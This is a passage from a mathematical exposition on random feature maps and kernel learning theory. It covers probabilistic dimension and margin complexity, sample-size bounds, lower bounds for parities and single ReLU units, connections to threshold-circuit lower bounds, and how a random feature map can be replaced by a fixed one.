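Josh Alman and Ryan Williams defined a stricter measure in 2017 called probabilistic sign-rank. It draws the map and the weights for every function together, before D is known, and each h must come out right on each single input with probability at least 1 − ε. This measure lies between the probabilistic dimension complexity and the approximate sign-rank. For the same ε and the 0/1 loss, the order is

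known distribution ≤ probabilistic dimension complexity ≤ probabilistic sign-rank ≤ approximate sign-rank ≤ exact dimension complexity.

Chornomaz and colleagues require the drawn map to allow an error of at most α with probability at least 1 − δ, rather than averaging the error over draws. It is easy to convert between the two versions. If the average error is 1%, then by Markov's inequality at most 10% of draws have an error above 10%. Conversely, if 99% of draws have an error of at most 1%, the average error is at most 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01, or about 2%.

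*The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent* (Karchmer and Malach, 2025) also relaxes the requirement that the map work for every function in the class. It puts a probability distribution μ on the class and lets the map depend on μ and fail on a fraction δ of the functions. For the remaining functions, the average error must still be at most ε under every input distribution. The smallest number of features that achieves this is called the average probabilistic dimension complexity, and it is never larger than the ordinary probabilistic version.

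### How the measures determine the sample size

Kamath and colleagues chose their definitions to match learning by minimising the training loss on m examples over all w. The learner succeeds if, for every function in the class, any minimiser it finds has expected loss at most ε on new inputs.

The standard guarantee for d features adds a term for overfitting to the training loss, and asks that

average training loss + C·√(d/m) ≤ ε,

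where C depends only on the loss. Call the smallest m for which some 𝒫 achieves this, for every function in the class and every input distribution, the guaranteed sample size. Kamath and colleagues prove that, for bounded losses and for losses with bounded slope, it lies between constant multiples of

dc_ε/ε² and dc_{ε/2}/ε²,

where dc_ε is the probabilistic dimension complexity at error ε.

The upper bound uses a random map with d = dc_{ε/2} features. The expected loss of the best weights for each draw, averaged over draws, is at most ε/2. For any fixed weights, the training loss equals the expected loss on average. The weights that minimise training loss do at least as well on the training data, so their average training loss is also at most ε/2. Choosing m = 4C²d/ε² makes the overfitting term ε/2 as well.

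For the lower bound, suppose the guarantee holds with m examples. Then the overfitting term alone is at most ε, so d ≤ ε²m/C². The fitted weights also have an expected loss of at most ε, so dc_ε ≤ d by definition. Therefore dc_ε ≤ ε²m/C².

The theorem for short weights has the same form and proof, with C·R/√m in place of C·√(d/m). The guaranteed sample size lies between constant multiples of mc_ε²/ε² and mc_{ε/2}²/ε², where mc is the probabilistic margin complexity. For classification, the learner minimises the margin loss on the training data, and the guarantee bounds the 0/1 loss on new inputs.

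The table applies both guarantees to the marked-item class with N = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, leaving out constants.

| Map | Examples by number of features | Examples by weight norm |
|---|---|---|
| Circle, 3 features, R ≈ 200,000 | 300 | 4 × 10¹² |
| One feature per input, 1,001 features, R = 3 | 100,000 | 900 |

Exact dimension complexity also gives a number of examples that is sufficient but not always necessary, because for some classes it is exponentially larger than the probabilistic measure.

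### No kernel escapes the bound for a known distribution

A learner might succeed with fewer examples than a standard guarantee requires. For example, the feature vectors might lie in an unusual arrangement that makes overfitting harmless. Kamath and colleagues rule out a large gain of this kind when the input distribution D is known. If any kernel or feature map, fixed or random and with any number of features, learns the class to error ε from m examples, then

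m ≥ dc_ε^D,

where dc_ε^D is the known-distribution version of the probabilistic dimension complexity.

The proof uses the representer theorem, the fact behind the kernel trick. It guarantees that some w minimising the training loss is a weighted sum of the training inputs' feature vectors. This also holds when the learner limits or penalises the length of w.

Now construct a new random feature map as follows.

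1. Draw φ as the original learner would.
2. Draw m inputs x₁, …, x_m from D, without labels.
3. Project φ(x) onto the space spanned by φ(x₁), …, φ(x_m), and use the coordinates in that space as features.

The new map has at most m features. Suppose the original learner is run on the m inputs labelled by a target h. Some minimiser lies in the spanned space, so a linear predictor on the new features equals it. The original learner's expected loss is at most ε for every minimiser, so the new map's average error is at most ε. The map is constructed without the labels, so the same random map works for every h in the class.

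With 1,000 training examples, the NTK of the small image network, which has 785,000 features, can therefore do no more than some random map with 1,000 features. The same is true of the Gaussian kernel, which has infinitely many features. Up to a rotation, the random map's features are those of the Nyström method with points drawn from D. The map is random even if the original kernel is fixed, because the points are random. A problem that requires at least d random features therefore also requires at least d training examples with any kernel. This is how bounds based on the statistical query dimension apply to kernels.

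This argument works only if D is known, because step 2 samples from D. A distribution-free learner still needs at least as many examples as the known-distribution measure requires for the worst D. Kamath and colleagues could not prove that it needs as many as the distribution-free measure would require, which may be more.

For a known distribution, the two results together give

dc_ε^D ≤ sample size ≤ constant × dc_{ε/2}^D/ε².

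At ε = 0.1, the two ends differ by a factor of 100 times the constant, ignoring the change from ε to ε/2. The lower bound for kernels also uses the dimension measure rather than the margin measure, so it does not show that a kernel method needs as many examples as its weight norm suggests.

### From short weights to few features

Random projection turns any feature map with weights of small norm R into one whose number of features depends only on R and the permitted error. This relies on a 1984 lemma by William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss, which states that random projections to a moderate number of dimensions approximately preserve inner products.

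Let A be a matrix with d rows whose entries are independent normal draws with mean 0 and variance 1/d. Replace φ(x) by Aφ(x) and w by Aw. The new output ⟨Aw, Aφ(x)⟩ is an average of d independent terms, each with mean ⟨w, φ(x)⟩. For feature vectors of length 1 and weights of length R, its variance is

(R² + ⟨w, φ(x)⟩²)/d.

So once d is well above R², the output rarely moves by as much as 1. If the original output was at least 1 on the correct side, the sign then rarely changes. Chornomaz and colleagues use an explicit bound from Ben-David and colleagues, by which the sign at any given input changes with probability at most

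4·exp(−d/(8R²)).

With d = 8R²·ln(4/η), this probability is at most η. It is the same for every input, so averaging over inputs from any distribution D also gives at most η. We can swap the order of the two averages, so for any D the fraction of inputs with a wrong sign, averaged over draws of A, is at most η. If the original map already had an average margin error of ε, the total is at most ε + η. Kamath and colleagues state the result as

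dc_{ε+η} ≤ constant × mc_ε² × log(1/η).

The older bound for fixed, exact maps has log(|H||X|) in place of log(1/η), where |H| is the number of functions and |X| the number of inputs. Its proof starts with the same projection, but one draw of A has to give the right sign for every function on every input. The chance of any mistake is at most |H||X| times the chance of a mistake for a single function and input. Once this product is below 1, some draw gets every sign right, and the learner can keep it as a fixed map. With infinitely many inputs, the product is infinite and the argument gives no bound.

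For the marked-item class, R = 3, so 8R² = 72. The table gives the number of features under each bound, with η = 0.01 for the random map.

| Inputs | Features before projection | Fixed, no errors | Random, average error 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 1,095 | 432 |
| 1 million | 1,000,001 | 2,090 | 432 |
| 1 billion | 1,000,000,001 | 3,084 | 432 |
| infinitely many | infinitely many | no bound | 432 |

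The random map in effect gives each item a random code of 432 numbers. If D puts all its probability on one input, an average error of 1% means that up to 1% of draws of the map give the wrong answer on that input. The bound is loose. A direct calculation shows that 50 features are enough to bring the error below 1%.

The projected feature counts in both columns are much larger than the circle map's three features, because projection uses only the class's weight norm. The logarithm in the fixed bound also grows quickly when the inputs are long bit strings. For 2¹⁰⁰ functions on 100-bit inputs with R = 3, the fixed bound is 10,082 features, while the random bound is still 432.

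For other losses, a shift in the output can matter even if the sign is right. If the loss changes by at most L per unit of output, Kamath and colleagues' bound is a constant times (L·R/η)², which grows much faster than log(1/η) as η shrinks. For the squared loss, the bound is a constant times R²(ε + η)/η², or R²/η when the original map has no error. In the marked-item class, the outputs are ±1 before projection and have variance 10/d afterwards, so the average squared loss is 5/d. An average loss of 0.01 takes 500 features, and 0.001 takes 5,000. Under the bound for the 0/1 loss, the same change in η raises the number of features only from 432 to 598.

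A class that needs few features can still need weights with a large norm. One example is the class of thresholds on the numbers 1 to n, where each function is −1 before some point and +1 from that point on. Two features, x and a constant, reproduce this class exactly for every n, but the smallest possible weight norm over all fixed exact maps grows like (2/π)·ln n.

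## Which functions are out of reach for every feature map, random or fixed?

Some classes of functions are out of reach for every feature map of moderate size, however the learner chooses it. The clearest example is the class of all parity functions under the squared loss, for which a short argument gives the exact number of features any map needs.

### Counting dimensions

The input is n uniformly random ±1 bits. A function of these bits is a list of 2ⁿ values, one per input. The 2ⁿ parities each have mean square 1 and are uncorrelated with each other. Since there are as many parities as inputs, they form a complete set of perpendicular axes for the space of all functions.

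Now fix one feature map with d features.

1. Every linear predictor is a weighted sum of the d features, so all the predictors together lie in a subspace of dimension at most d.
2. The best predictor for a parity is its perpendicular projection onto that subspace. If the projection has mean square s, the squared loss is ½(1 − s). So s is the share of the parity that the features capture.
3. Choose perpendicular axes of mean square 1 for the subspace. The captured share of a parity is the sum of its squared correlations with these axes. The squared correlations of any one axis with all the parities add up to 1, because the parities are a complete set. Added up over all the parities, the captured shares therefore equal the dimension of the subspace, which is at most d.
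4. On average over the parities, the captured share is at most d/2ⁿ and the loss is at least ½(1 − d/2ⁿ).

With n = 30 and a million features, the average captured share is at most 0.093%, so the average loss is at least 0.4995. A predictor that always outputs 0 has a loss of 0.5.

Nothing in the argument depends on how the learner obtained the map, so the bound holds for every draw of a random map, and therefore also on average over draws. If a random map has an average loss of at most ε on each parity, then ½(1 − d/2ⁿ) ≤ ε, which means

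d ≥ (1 − 2ε) · 2ⁿ.

For 30 bits and ε = 0.1, that is 859 million features.

A map can still do very well on a few parities. If its million features are themselves parities, it represents those exactly and captures nothing of the others. If the learner instead picks d parities at random as its features, every parity has the same small chance of being included, and the average loss on each is exactly ½(1 − d/2ⁿ). A fixed map can use d features that each equal 1 on one particular input and 0 everywhere else. The predictor then memorises d inputs and outputs 0 on the others, which gives the same loss for every parity. Random and fixed maps therefore need exactly the same number of features in this case.

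By the representer theorem argument, learning 30-bit parities to a squared loss of 0.1 takes at least 859 million examples with any kernel, even one with infinitely many features. Choosing any parity consistent with 508 random examples achieves the same loss with probability 99%.

The argument also works for smaller classes of parities, such as the 161,700 products of three different bits out of 100. To reach a loss of 0.1 on all of them, any map needs at least 129,360 features and any kernel needs at least that many examples, whereas checking the candidates one by one takes 332 examples.

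### Functions that are only nearly uncorrelated

Most classes contain no large set of perfectly uncorrelated functions, but many contain a large set of nearly uncorrelated ones. The statistical query (SQ) dimension, which Avrim Blum and colleagues introduced in 1994, measures how large such a set can be. For functions of mean square 1, it is the largest t for which the class contains t functions whose pairwise correlations are all at most 1/(2t) in absolute value. The name refers to algorithms that learn only from averages over the data and so have difficulty telling uncorrelated functions apart.

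Kamath and colleagues use a more general measure, the min-eigenvalue dimension. Write the pairwise correlations of t functions in a t × t table. The measure is the largest t for which some t functions in the class have a table with no eigenvalue below a chosen λ. This condition means that no weighted sum Σvᵢhᵢ of the functions nearly cancels, because its mean square is always at least λ·Σvᵢ². Their theorem is that, for a known input distribution, the squared loss and any random map,

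d ≥ (1 − 2ε/λ) · t.

To prove the theorem, suppose that a random map with d features has an average loss of at most ε on each of the t functions. Then some single draw has an average loss of at most ε across the t functions. We fix that draw and let pᵢ be its best predictor for hᵢ, with error eᵢ = hᵢ − pᵢ. The t predictors lie in a space of dimension d, so there are at least t − d perpendicular unit vectors v for which Σvᵢpᵢ = 0. For each of them, Σvᵢeᵢ = Σvᵢhᵢ, which has mean square at least λ. The total mean square error is therefore at least λ(t − d). But it is at most 2εt by assumption, and rearranging gives the theorem.

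If a random map does well on each function in a list, on average over its draws, then at least one draw does well on average across the list. To rule out random maps, it is therefore enough to find a list of functions on which every fixed map does badly on average.

For parities λ = 1, which gives the bound (1 − 2ε)·2ⁿ again. If the pairwise correlations are at most 1/(2t), a standard result on eigenvalues (Gershgorin's circle theorem) gives λ ≥ ½, so

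d ≥ (1 − 4ε) × SQ dimension.

This version is easier to apply but weaker, since it gives no bound once ε reaches ¼. It can also fail completely to show that a class is hard. An example is the class with one function for each nonconstant parity, equal to √2 where the parity is +1 and 0 where it is −1. Any two of these functions have correlation ½, so the class has SQ dimension 1. Yet every eigenvalue of their correlation table is at least ½, and the general theorem requires (1 − 4ε)(2ⁿ − 1) features. The correlations come only from a constant term that all the functions share, which a single extra feature would account for.

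### A single neuron

Yehudai and Shamir proved a similar limit for a single ReLU unit, max(0, w*·x + b*), which is a less artificial function than a parity. Their result applies when the n coordinates of x are independent standard normal draws.

Yehudai and Shamir start with the linear function w*·x, where w* has length 1, and use the inner products of x with d random directions as features. A fixed map whose features are the n coordinates of x represents every such function exactly. The random directions span a random d-dimensional subspace, and the projection of w* onto it has squared length d/n on average. They show that for d ≤ n/2, the mean square error is at least ¼ with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast in n.

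Nonlinear functions are much harder for feature maps, because far more of them can be mutually uncorrelated. The waves sin(w·x) are an example. For normal inputs, two waves with long, different weight vectors w and w' have a correlation of about exp(−|w − w'|²/2), unless w' is close to −w. When the vectors are 6 apart, this is 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. A sphere of radius n has room for exponentially many vectors this far apart, so there are exponentially many nearly uncorrelated waves, which serve the same purpose as the parities.

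Adding and subtracting about 6n² ReLU units with evenly spaced biases gives a zigzag ψ(w·x) that rises and falls between −1 and 1. If the features could approximate every ReLU unit closely enough, they could approximate every such zigzag too. They cannot approximate every zigzag, so there is at least one ReLU unit they cannot approximate that closely.

Yehudai and Shamir's theorem covers features drawn from any distribution, as long as their typical size is not exponentially large. For some w* of length n³ and some bias b* of size at most 6n⁴ + 1, the squared error stays above 1/50 with high probability unless

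(number of features) × (largest output weight) ≥ e^(cn)/(200n⁴),

where c is an unspecified constant. (The proof gives 1/50 for the root-mean-square error. For the squared error, w* and b* have to be a few times larger.) If the features depend on x only through a random first layer without a preferred direction, as in an ordinary network, then every w* of that length is out of reach for some bias. Yehudai and Shamir contrast this with gradient descent on the neuron itself, which is known to learn such targets, at least without a bias.

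The theorem leaves open whether a moderate number of features with enormous output weights could succeed. The proof bounds each feature's correlation with the zigzag separately, and large weights could make many tiny correlations add up to something useful. Yehudai and Shamir conjectured that the condition on the weights was unnecessary.

Kamath and colleagues proved the conjecture by counting dimensions instead, since the dimension of a subspace does not depend on the length of the weights. They draw about e^(cn/3)/2 random vectors w of length n and show that the resulting zigzags can all be nearly uncorrelated at once, so the SQ dimension is exponential in n. For any ε below ¼, a random map therefore needs exponentially many features to approximate every ReLU unit in their class, whatever the output weights. The class consists of units with weight vectors of length up to order n³ and biases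 up to order n⁴. The proof uses 14n³ and 98n⁴, multiplied by about √3 to scale the zigzags to mean square 1.

In 100 dimensions, 14n³ is 14 million, so the unit's output is typically in the millions, while the theorem requires a squared loss below ¼. Yehudai and Shamir note that the result also holds for a shorter w* if the required error is smaller. For a w* of length 1, it applies only to root-mean-square errors below 1/(50n³), which is 2 × 10⁻⁸ for n = 100. This is compatible with the upper bound of Hsu and colleagues, who showed that polynomially many random ReLU units can approximate any function of bounded slope on the cube to a fixed accuracy. So a single neuron of ordinary size is out of reach only if the required error shrinks polynomially as the dimension grows.

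### When only the sign has to be right

The limits are much weaker for the 0/1 loss. Under the squared loss at ε = 0.1, the four parities of two bits (the constant, x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂) need four features, but three are enough to get the right sign on every input. The three features are a constant and the two coordinates of a plane in which three inputs are the corners of a triangle and the fourth is in its middle. A straight line can separate any two of these points from the other two, so some linear combination of the features has the right sign for each parity, including XOR.

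This extends to 30 bits by splitting them into 15 pairs with three features each. The features of the combined map are all the products of one feature from each pair, so there are 3¹⁵, or about 14 million. The product of the 15 pairs' linear predictors is a linear predictor on these combined features, and its sign is the parity. So 14 million features are enough to get the sign of every parity right on every input, while a squared loss of 0.1 requires 859 million.

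Allowing a few errors on uniform inputs makes an even simpler map work. Consider the parity of all 30 bits and let W be the number of bits equal to −1. The parity is +1 when W is even and −1 when it is odd, and W is usually close to 15. The polynomial

(W − 11.5)(W − 12.5) ⋯ (W − 18.5)

has degree 8 and changes sign at every step from W = 11 to W = 19, just as the parity does. With the right overall sign, it is correct throughout that range and at every other value of W outside it, so it errs on 6.8% of inputs. Since W is a linear function of the bits, the polynomial is a linear predictor on the products of at most 8 bits, of which there are 8.7 million. The same features work at least as well for parities of fewer bits.

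Each of these products is itself a parity, and all of them are uncorrelated with the parity of all 30 bits, so the best predictor under the squared loss is the constant 0. Under the 0/1 loss, a polynomial in the same features has the right sign on 93% of inputs. Its outputs have size 43 at W = 15, 7,900 at W = 11 and more than two billion at W = 30, so no rescaling brings them all close to ±1, as a small squared loss would require.

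### Picking out one bit

Kamath and colleagues do prove a lower bound for the 0/1 loss, for a very simple class. Each of its n functions returns one of the n input bits, hᵢ(x) = xᵢ, and the inputs are uniformly random. They show that any random map with an average error of at most ε needs at least

n · (1 − h(ε)) / (4 log₂(16e/(1 − h(ε))))

features, minus a term that becomes negligible for large n. Here h(ε) = ε log₂(1/ε) + (1 − ε) log₂(1/(1 − ε)) is the binary entropy function. At ε = 0.1 the bound is about n/48. The raw bits themselves are n features that make no errors, so the bound has the right order of magnitude.

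The proof is a counting argument. The class forms a table of signs with n rows, one per function, and 2ⁿ columns, one per input. Every possible column of signs appears exactly once, so n randomly chosen columns form an almost uniformly random n × n table of signs. Of the 2^(n²) possible tables, d features can exactly reproduce at most (8en/d)^(2dn), and allowing errors on a fraction ε of the entries multiplies this bound by about 2^(h(ε)n²). Unless d is proportional to n, the features therefore come close to only a tiny fraction of all tables, and almost every block of n columns contains many errors.

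For inputs of n = 1,000,000 bits, the bound implies that every kernel needs about 21,000 examples to reach an error of 10%. A learner who looks for a single bit that agrees with all the labels needs about 185. The number of examples a kernel needs is exponential in the VC dimension, which is at most log₂ n for this class. But reading one input takes n steps, so the bound does not show that a kernel takes more computing time than the direct method. The squared-loss bound for parities is far stronger in this respect, because 2ⁿ is exponential in the length of the input.

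The single-bit functions are also parities, so any map that handles all parities needs at least n/48 features. The table covers the parities of 400 bits. Its second row uses a lower bound of √(2ⁿ) that Jürgen Forster proved in 2002.

| Requirement for 400-bit parities | Features proven necessary | Features known to be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Squared loss of 0.1, uniform inputs | 2 × 10¹²⁰ | 2 × 10¹²⁰ |
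| Right sign on every input | 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ | 3 × 10⁹⁵ |
| Wrong sign on at most 10% of uniform inputs | about 8 | 5 × 10⁴⁰ |

### Why better bounds for the sign are hard to prove

The gap in the last row is connected to an old problem about circuits. A threshold gate outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise. A depth-2 threshold circuit feeds the outputs of one layer of such gates into a final gate.

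Suppose it takes N bits to write down a function h from the class together with an input x, and that a depth-2 threshold circuit with s gates computes h(x) from these bits. Alman and Williams proved that a random map with at most a constant times s²N²/ε features then has an error of at most ε on every input. So a proof that an explicit class needs more features than any power of N would also show that depth-2 threshold circuits for that class need more gates than any power of N. Nobody has proved such a lower bound on gates for any explicit function. Kamath and colleagues suggest that this may be why comparisons of deep learning with kernels have concentrated on the squared loss.

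For parities, N = 2n and the circuit must compute the inner product of two bit strings modulo 2. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) notes that exponential lower bounds are known for this function if the gates in one of the two layers have integer weights of polynomial size. Without that restriction, the known bounds are much smaller. In 2016, Daniel Kane and Williams proved a lower bound of about N^1.5 gates for a function that is easy to compute.

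*Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits* (Chen, Tal and Wang, March 2026) raised the exponent to any number below 2.5, but for a function that may take exponential time to compute, even with an oracle for NP problems. *Almost-Everywhere Near-Cubic Wire Lower Bounds for SYM ∘ THR and THR ∘ THR* (Nag, 2026) proved an almost cubic bound on the number of connections for a function of the same type. These bounds are all powers of N, so the barrier remained in autumn 2026. For a related kind of circuit, which adds up the outputs of gates that test for exact equality, *Kronecker Powers, Orthogonal Vectors, and the Asymptotic Spectrum* (2025) describes the corresponding question as a major problem that has been open for decades.

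Despite this barrier, the linear lower bound for single bits could be raised to about N⁵ without any new result about circuits. Beyond that, by Alman and Williams' formula, a proof that some easily computed class needs more features at constant error would imply a better gate bound than Kane and Williams'. A breakthrough on circuits would not by itself show that any class needs many features, because the implication holds only from features to circuits.

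Kamath and colleagues cite a 2008 result by Maria-Florina Balcan, Blum and Nathan Srebro, which shows that a small hinge loss is possible only with a weight norm R of at least order √(SQ dimension). For the parities of 30 bits, that is 32,768 times an unspecified constant, so a kernel learner with a small weight norm cannot learn parities under this loss. It is an open question whether a large SQ dimension also requires a large number of features.

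### Parities under every input distribution

The polynomial in W works for uniform inputs, but an opponent can defeat it by putting all the probability on inputs with W = 10, where it is always wrong. Bindua and colleagues showed in 2026 that one fixed map can handle every input distribution at a similar cost. The approximate sign-rank of the parities on m bits is at least of order m and at most

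m^(O(√m · log(1/ε))).

The table of parities is called the Hadamard matrix. The upper bound grows more slowly than any fixed power of 2ᵐ, whereas Forster's lower bound on the exact sign-rank is 2^(m/2).

The upper bound uses random polynomials that Alman and Williams constructed in 2015. On any given string of bits, such a polynomial outputs the correct parity with probability at least 1 − ε, and its degree is only of order √m·log(1/ε). Each polynomial is a weighted sum of products of a few input bits, so the products can be fixed features and only the weights need to be random. A map of that kind is equivalent to a fixed map that errs on at most a share ε of inputs under every distribution. The number of products gives the upper bound. Alman and Williams had already used these polynomials for random feature maps, and Bindua and colleagues observed that the features can be fixed.

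For the lower bound, write the bits as 0 and 1 and take the m inputs that contain a single 1. The parities label these inputs in all 2ᵐ possible ways. With d features, linear predictors can produce at most C(m, 0) + … + C(m, d) different labellings of m points, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k of them. If a predictor may err on a share ε ≤ 1/2 of the points, each labelling it produces is close enough to at most 2^(h(ε)m) of the parity labellings, where h is the binary entropy. Covering all 2ᵐ therefore requires h(d/m) + h(ε) ≥ 1 for d up to m/2. At ε = 0.1, d must be at least about 0.12m, which is 49 features for 400 bits.

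The true number of features needed could be anywhere between these bounds. Parities might still need more features than any power of m, but proving this would break the circuit barrier.

Most classes are hard, even when only the sign counts. For a class whose functions are the rows of an N × N table filled with coin flips, Kamath and colleagues' counting argument shows that, with high probability, even a random map designed for uniform inputs needs about N/48 features for an error of 10%. Bindua and colleagues give a slightly weaker bound, of order N/log²N, for fixed maps that must work under every distribution. These arguments show that hard tables exist but don't identify one. Bindua and colleagues list as an open problem finding an explicit family of N × N tables whose approximate sign-rank, for an error rate fixed above zero, grows at least as a power of N.

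## Can a fixed feature map replace a random one if both may make small errors?

A fixed feature map can need far fewer features if it is allowed to make errors. Bun and Juvekar (2026), in *UPP^cc is Not Closed Under Intersection*, give a class for which one fixed map with 2d + 1 features errs on at most a third of inputs under every distribution, while a map without errors needs a number of features exponential in d. So to see what randomness adds, we have to compare a random map with a fixed map that may also make errors. The result depends on whether we measure the weight norm or the number of features.

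### Joining all the draws into one map

Suppose a learner picks one of k feature maps φ₁, …, φ_k, each with the same probability. A fixed alternative is to use all of them at once:

Φ(x) = (φ₁(x), …, φ_k(x)) / √k.

The inner product of two such vectors is the average of the k kernels, so the kernel of Φ is the mean kernel. *Compact Random Feature Maps* (2013) joins and scales maps in the same way to approximate polynomial kernels. If the learner draws from infinitely many maps, Φ(x) is an infinite list, but the kernel trick requires only the mean kernel.

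Fix a target h and an input distribution D, and let wᵢ be the best weight vector of norm at most R for the map φᵢ. Let Φ have the weights W = (w₁, …, w_k)/√k.

1. The squared length of W is the average of the squared lengths of the wᵢ, so W has norm at most R. In the same way, Φ(x) has length at most 1 if every φᵢ(x) does.
2. The output ⟨W, Φ(x)⟩ is the average of the k separate outputs.
3. For a convex loss, the loss of an average output is at most the average of the losses. This is Jensen's inequality.

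Averaged over the inputs, the joined map's loss is at most the average loss of the random map. For example, if the true label is 1 and two draws output 0.5 and 1.5, each has a loss of 0.125 (half the squared error), while their average, 1, has zero loss.

Φ does not depend on h or D, so the argument holds both for a known distribution and for all distributions at once. Under the squared and hinge losses, a random map's loss, averaged over the draw, is therefore never lower than that of its mean kernel at the same weight norm. The norm-based guarantee gives the same sample size for both. Kamath and colleagues left open whether a random map that may make errors can use weights of much smaller norm than a fixed map that may not make any. For convex losses, any such gap would come only from allowing errors.

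### The mean kernels of the three random maps

The mean kernel of random Fourier features is the Gaussian kernel, for any number of features. In the cosine-and-sine version every feature vector has length exactly 1, so the argument applies directly. The Gaussian kernel with norm 10 can therefore reach any average hinge loss that 100 such features reach with weights of norm 10. The quadrature rules of Dao and colleagues also give a fixed feature map, but they only approximate this kernel.

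For a network with one hidden layer of any width, the mean conjugate kernel and the mean NTK equal the infinite-width kernels. For a deeper network, the comparison applies to the mean kernel at the network's actual width. Some draws of the weights give feature vectors longer than 1, but a bound on their average squared length is enough for the argument.

So a finite network with frozen random features has no advantage in weight norm over its mean kernel. A lucky draw of the features can still beat the mean kernel on a particular target, but the learner draws the map before seeing any labels and cannot recognise such a draw.

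### What averaging does not preserve

The joined map has as many features as all the draws together, which is infinitely many for Fourier features and for networks with Gaussian weights. A bound on the number of features therefore does not constrain the mean kernel.

Jensen's inequality also fails for the 0/1 loss, which is not convex. If the true label is +1 and three draws output 1, 1 and −10, two have the right sign but the average, −2.67, does not. Bounding the length of the weights limits this effect. If feature vectors have length at most 1 and weights have norm at most R, every output is between −R and R, so the hinge loss is at most 1 + R where the margin loss is 1, and zero elsewhere. A random map with an average margin loss of ε therefore has an average hinge loss of at most (1 + R)ε. The mean kernel's hinge loss is no larger, and the 0/1 loss never exceeds the hinge loss, so the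 mean kernel gets the wrong sign on at most a (1 + R)ε fraction of inputs. With ε = 1%, this bound is 4% for R = 3 but above 100% for R = 100.

The argument also doesn't settle what happens when the learner fits the weights to a few examples, because it compares the best weights on each side. In this example, the mean kernel does worse than the random map. Two inputs, a and b, both have label 1. The learner sees only a and picks the shortest weight vector that fits it. The random map has two equally likely draws.

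| | Kernel of a with itself | Kernel of a with b | Prediction at b | Squared loss at b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Draw 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean kernel | 0.505 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.49 |

The random map has an average loss of 0.25 at b, and the mean kernel has a loss of 0.49. Draw 2 generalises correctly, but its kernel is so small that it hardly affects the mean. Averaging the two separate predictions gives 0.5, with a loss of 0.125. This average is also a linear predictor on the joined map, but the learner doesn't choose it because its squared weight norm is 50.5, while the fit with the smallest norm has 2.0. A similar effect is conceivable in networks that are about as deep as they are wide, because their kernels vary enormously in size from draw to draw. A learner can avoid it by fitting each draw separately and averaging the predictions. Under a convex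 loss, the averaged prediction never has a higher loss than the draws have on average.

### Joining copies to serve every target

If the number of features matters, the learner can join the features from a limited number of draws of the random map. Suppose the input distribution D is known, the function class H is finite, and a random map with d features has average error at most ε on each function in H.

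By Markov's inequality, at most half of the draws have an error above 2ε for any one function. If we draw k maps independently and place them side by side, we get kd features. To predict a function h, the learner uses the weights of whichever copy is best for h and sets the others to zero. The error exceeds 2ε only if it does so for all k copies, which has probability at most 2^(−k). The probability that this happens for some function in the class H is therefore at most |H| · 2^(−k). This is below 1 when k exceeds log₂|H|, so some set of k draws gives an error of at most 2ε for every function in H, and the learner can use that set instead of random draws.

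For |H| = 2²⁰, about a million functions, 21 copies are enough. If the random map has 100 features, the fixed one has 2,100. The factor of 2 in the error is arbitrary, and the table shows how large the fixed map must be for other factors.

| Error of the fixed map | Copies | Features |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1ε | 146 | 14,600 |
| 2ε | 21 | 2,100 |
| 10ε | 7 | 700 |

The argument works for any loss that is never negative, including the squared loss. It proves only that a good set of draws exists, but finding one is easy, because a random set of 30 copies instead of 21 works with probability above 99.9%. The main drawback is that the fixed map needs more examples. By the d/ε² rule, at ε = 0.1, its 2,100 features need 210,000 examples, compared with 10,000 for the random map.

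The class of functions can be infinite. For the 0/1 loss and a class of VC dimension V, copies that give error 2ε for every function in Haussler's finite list give error 3ε for the whole class. The logarithm of the list's length is of order V·log(1/ε), so a number of copies of that order is enough. If the distribution is known, randomness can therefore reduce the number of features by at most a factor of order V·log(1/ε), ignoring the change in error.

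Random Fourier features drawn with Bach's weighting don't need the copies, because one good draw approximates every function of norm at most 1 in the kernel's space.

### One fixed map for every distribution of inputs

In the distribution-free setting, the best copy for a function may depend on the distribution D. There are infinitely many distributions, so a union bound over functions alone is no longer enough. Controlling the error at every input avoids this problem, but it requires the set X of inputs to be finite.

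First, fix a function h and think of a game in which an opponent picks an input and the learner picks a rule that assigns weights to each possible draw of φ. For every distribution over inputs, some rule has an average error of at most ε. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, there is then one randomised rule that works against every input. With that rule, the probability of a wrong sign at any given x, over the draw of φ and of the weights, is at most ε. (This also shows that on finite domains, the probabilistic dimension complexity equals the seemingly stricter probabilistic sign-rank of Alman and Williams.)

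Next, draw k maps independently, together with weights for every function. At a given x, each copy is wrong with probability at most ε. By Hoeffding's inequality, the share of wrong copies exceeds ε + δ with probability at most e^(−2kδ²). There are |H||X| pairs of a function and an input, so once

k > ln(|H||X|) / (2δ²),

some outcome of the draws keeps the share of wrong copies at or below ε + δ for every pair at once. Fix that outcome and join the k maps.

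Take any function h and any distribution D. The average error of the k copies under D is at most ε + δ, so at least one copy has error no larger than this. The learner puts all the weight on that copy. The joined map is therefore a fixed map with kd features that works for every function and every distribution.

With 2²⁰ functions and 2²⁰ inputs (about a million each), ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives 1,387 copies, so a random map with 100 features becomes a fixed map with 138,700. Hoeffding's inequality does not take into account how small the 1% error rate is. Chernoff's bound does, and reduces the number to 165 copies, or 16,500 features.

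Bindua and colleagues published a closely related argument, which they compare to Leonard Adleman's 1978 method of removing randomness from algorithms. Their feature map is already fixed, and they remove the randomness from the weights. For each function, there are on the order of log|X| linear predictors on that map whose majority vote is correct on every input. For a million inputs and ε = 0.1, their bound gives 45 predictors. However, a majority vote of linear predictors is not itself a linear predictor.

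Joining copies of a random map gives a fixed map with more features by a factor of at most order log(|H||X|)/δ². For 2ⁿ functions on n-bit inputs, the logarithm is about 1.4n, so the increase is at most polynomial in n. The bound gives no limit when X is infinite.

### Half-spaces with a margin

The logarithm cannot be removed entirely, at least for classes whose functions are undefined on some inputs. A basic example from learning theory shows this. The inputs are unit vectors x in n dimensions, and each unit vector w defines a function. The function labels x with the sign of ⟨w, x⟩ if |⟨w, x⟩| exceeds 1/3, and is undefined otherwise. A distribution of inputs for this function must put all its probability where the function is defined, so the data have a margin of at least 1/3.

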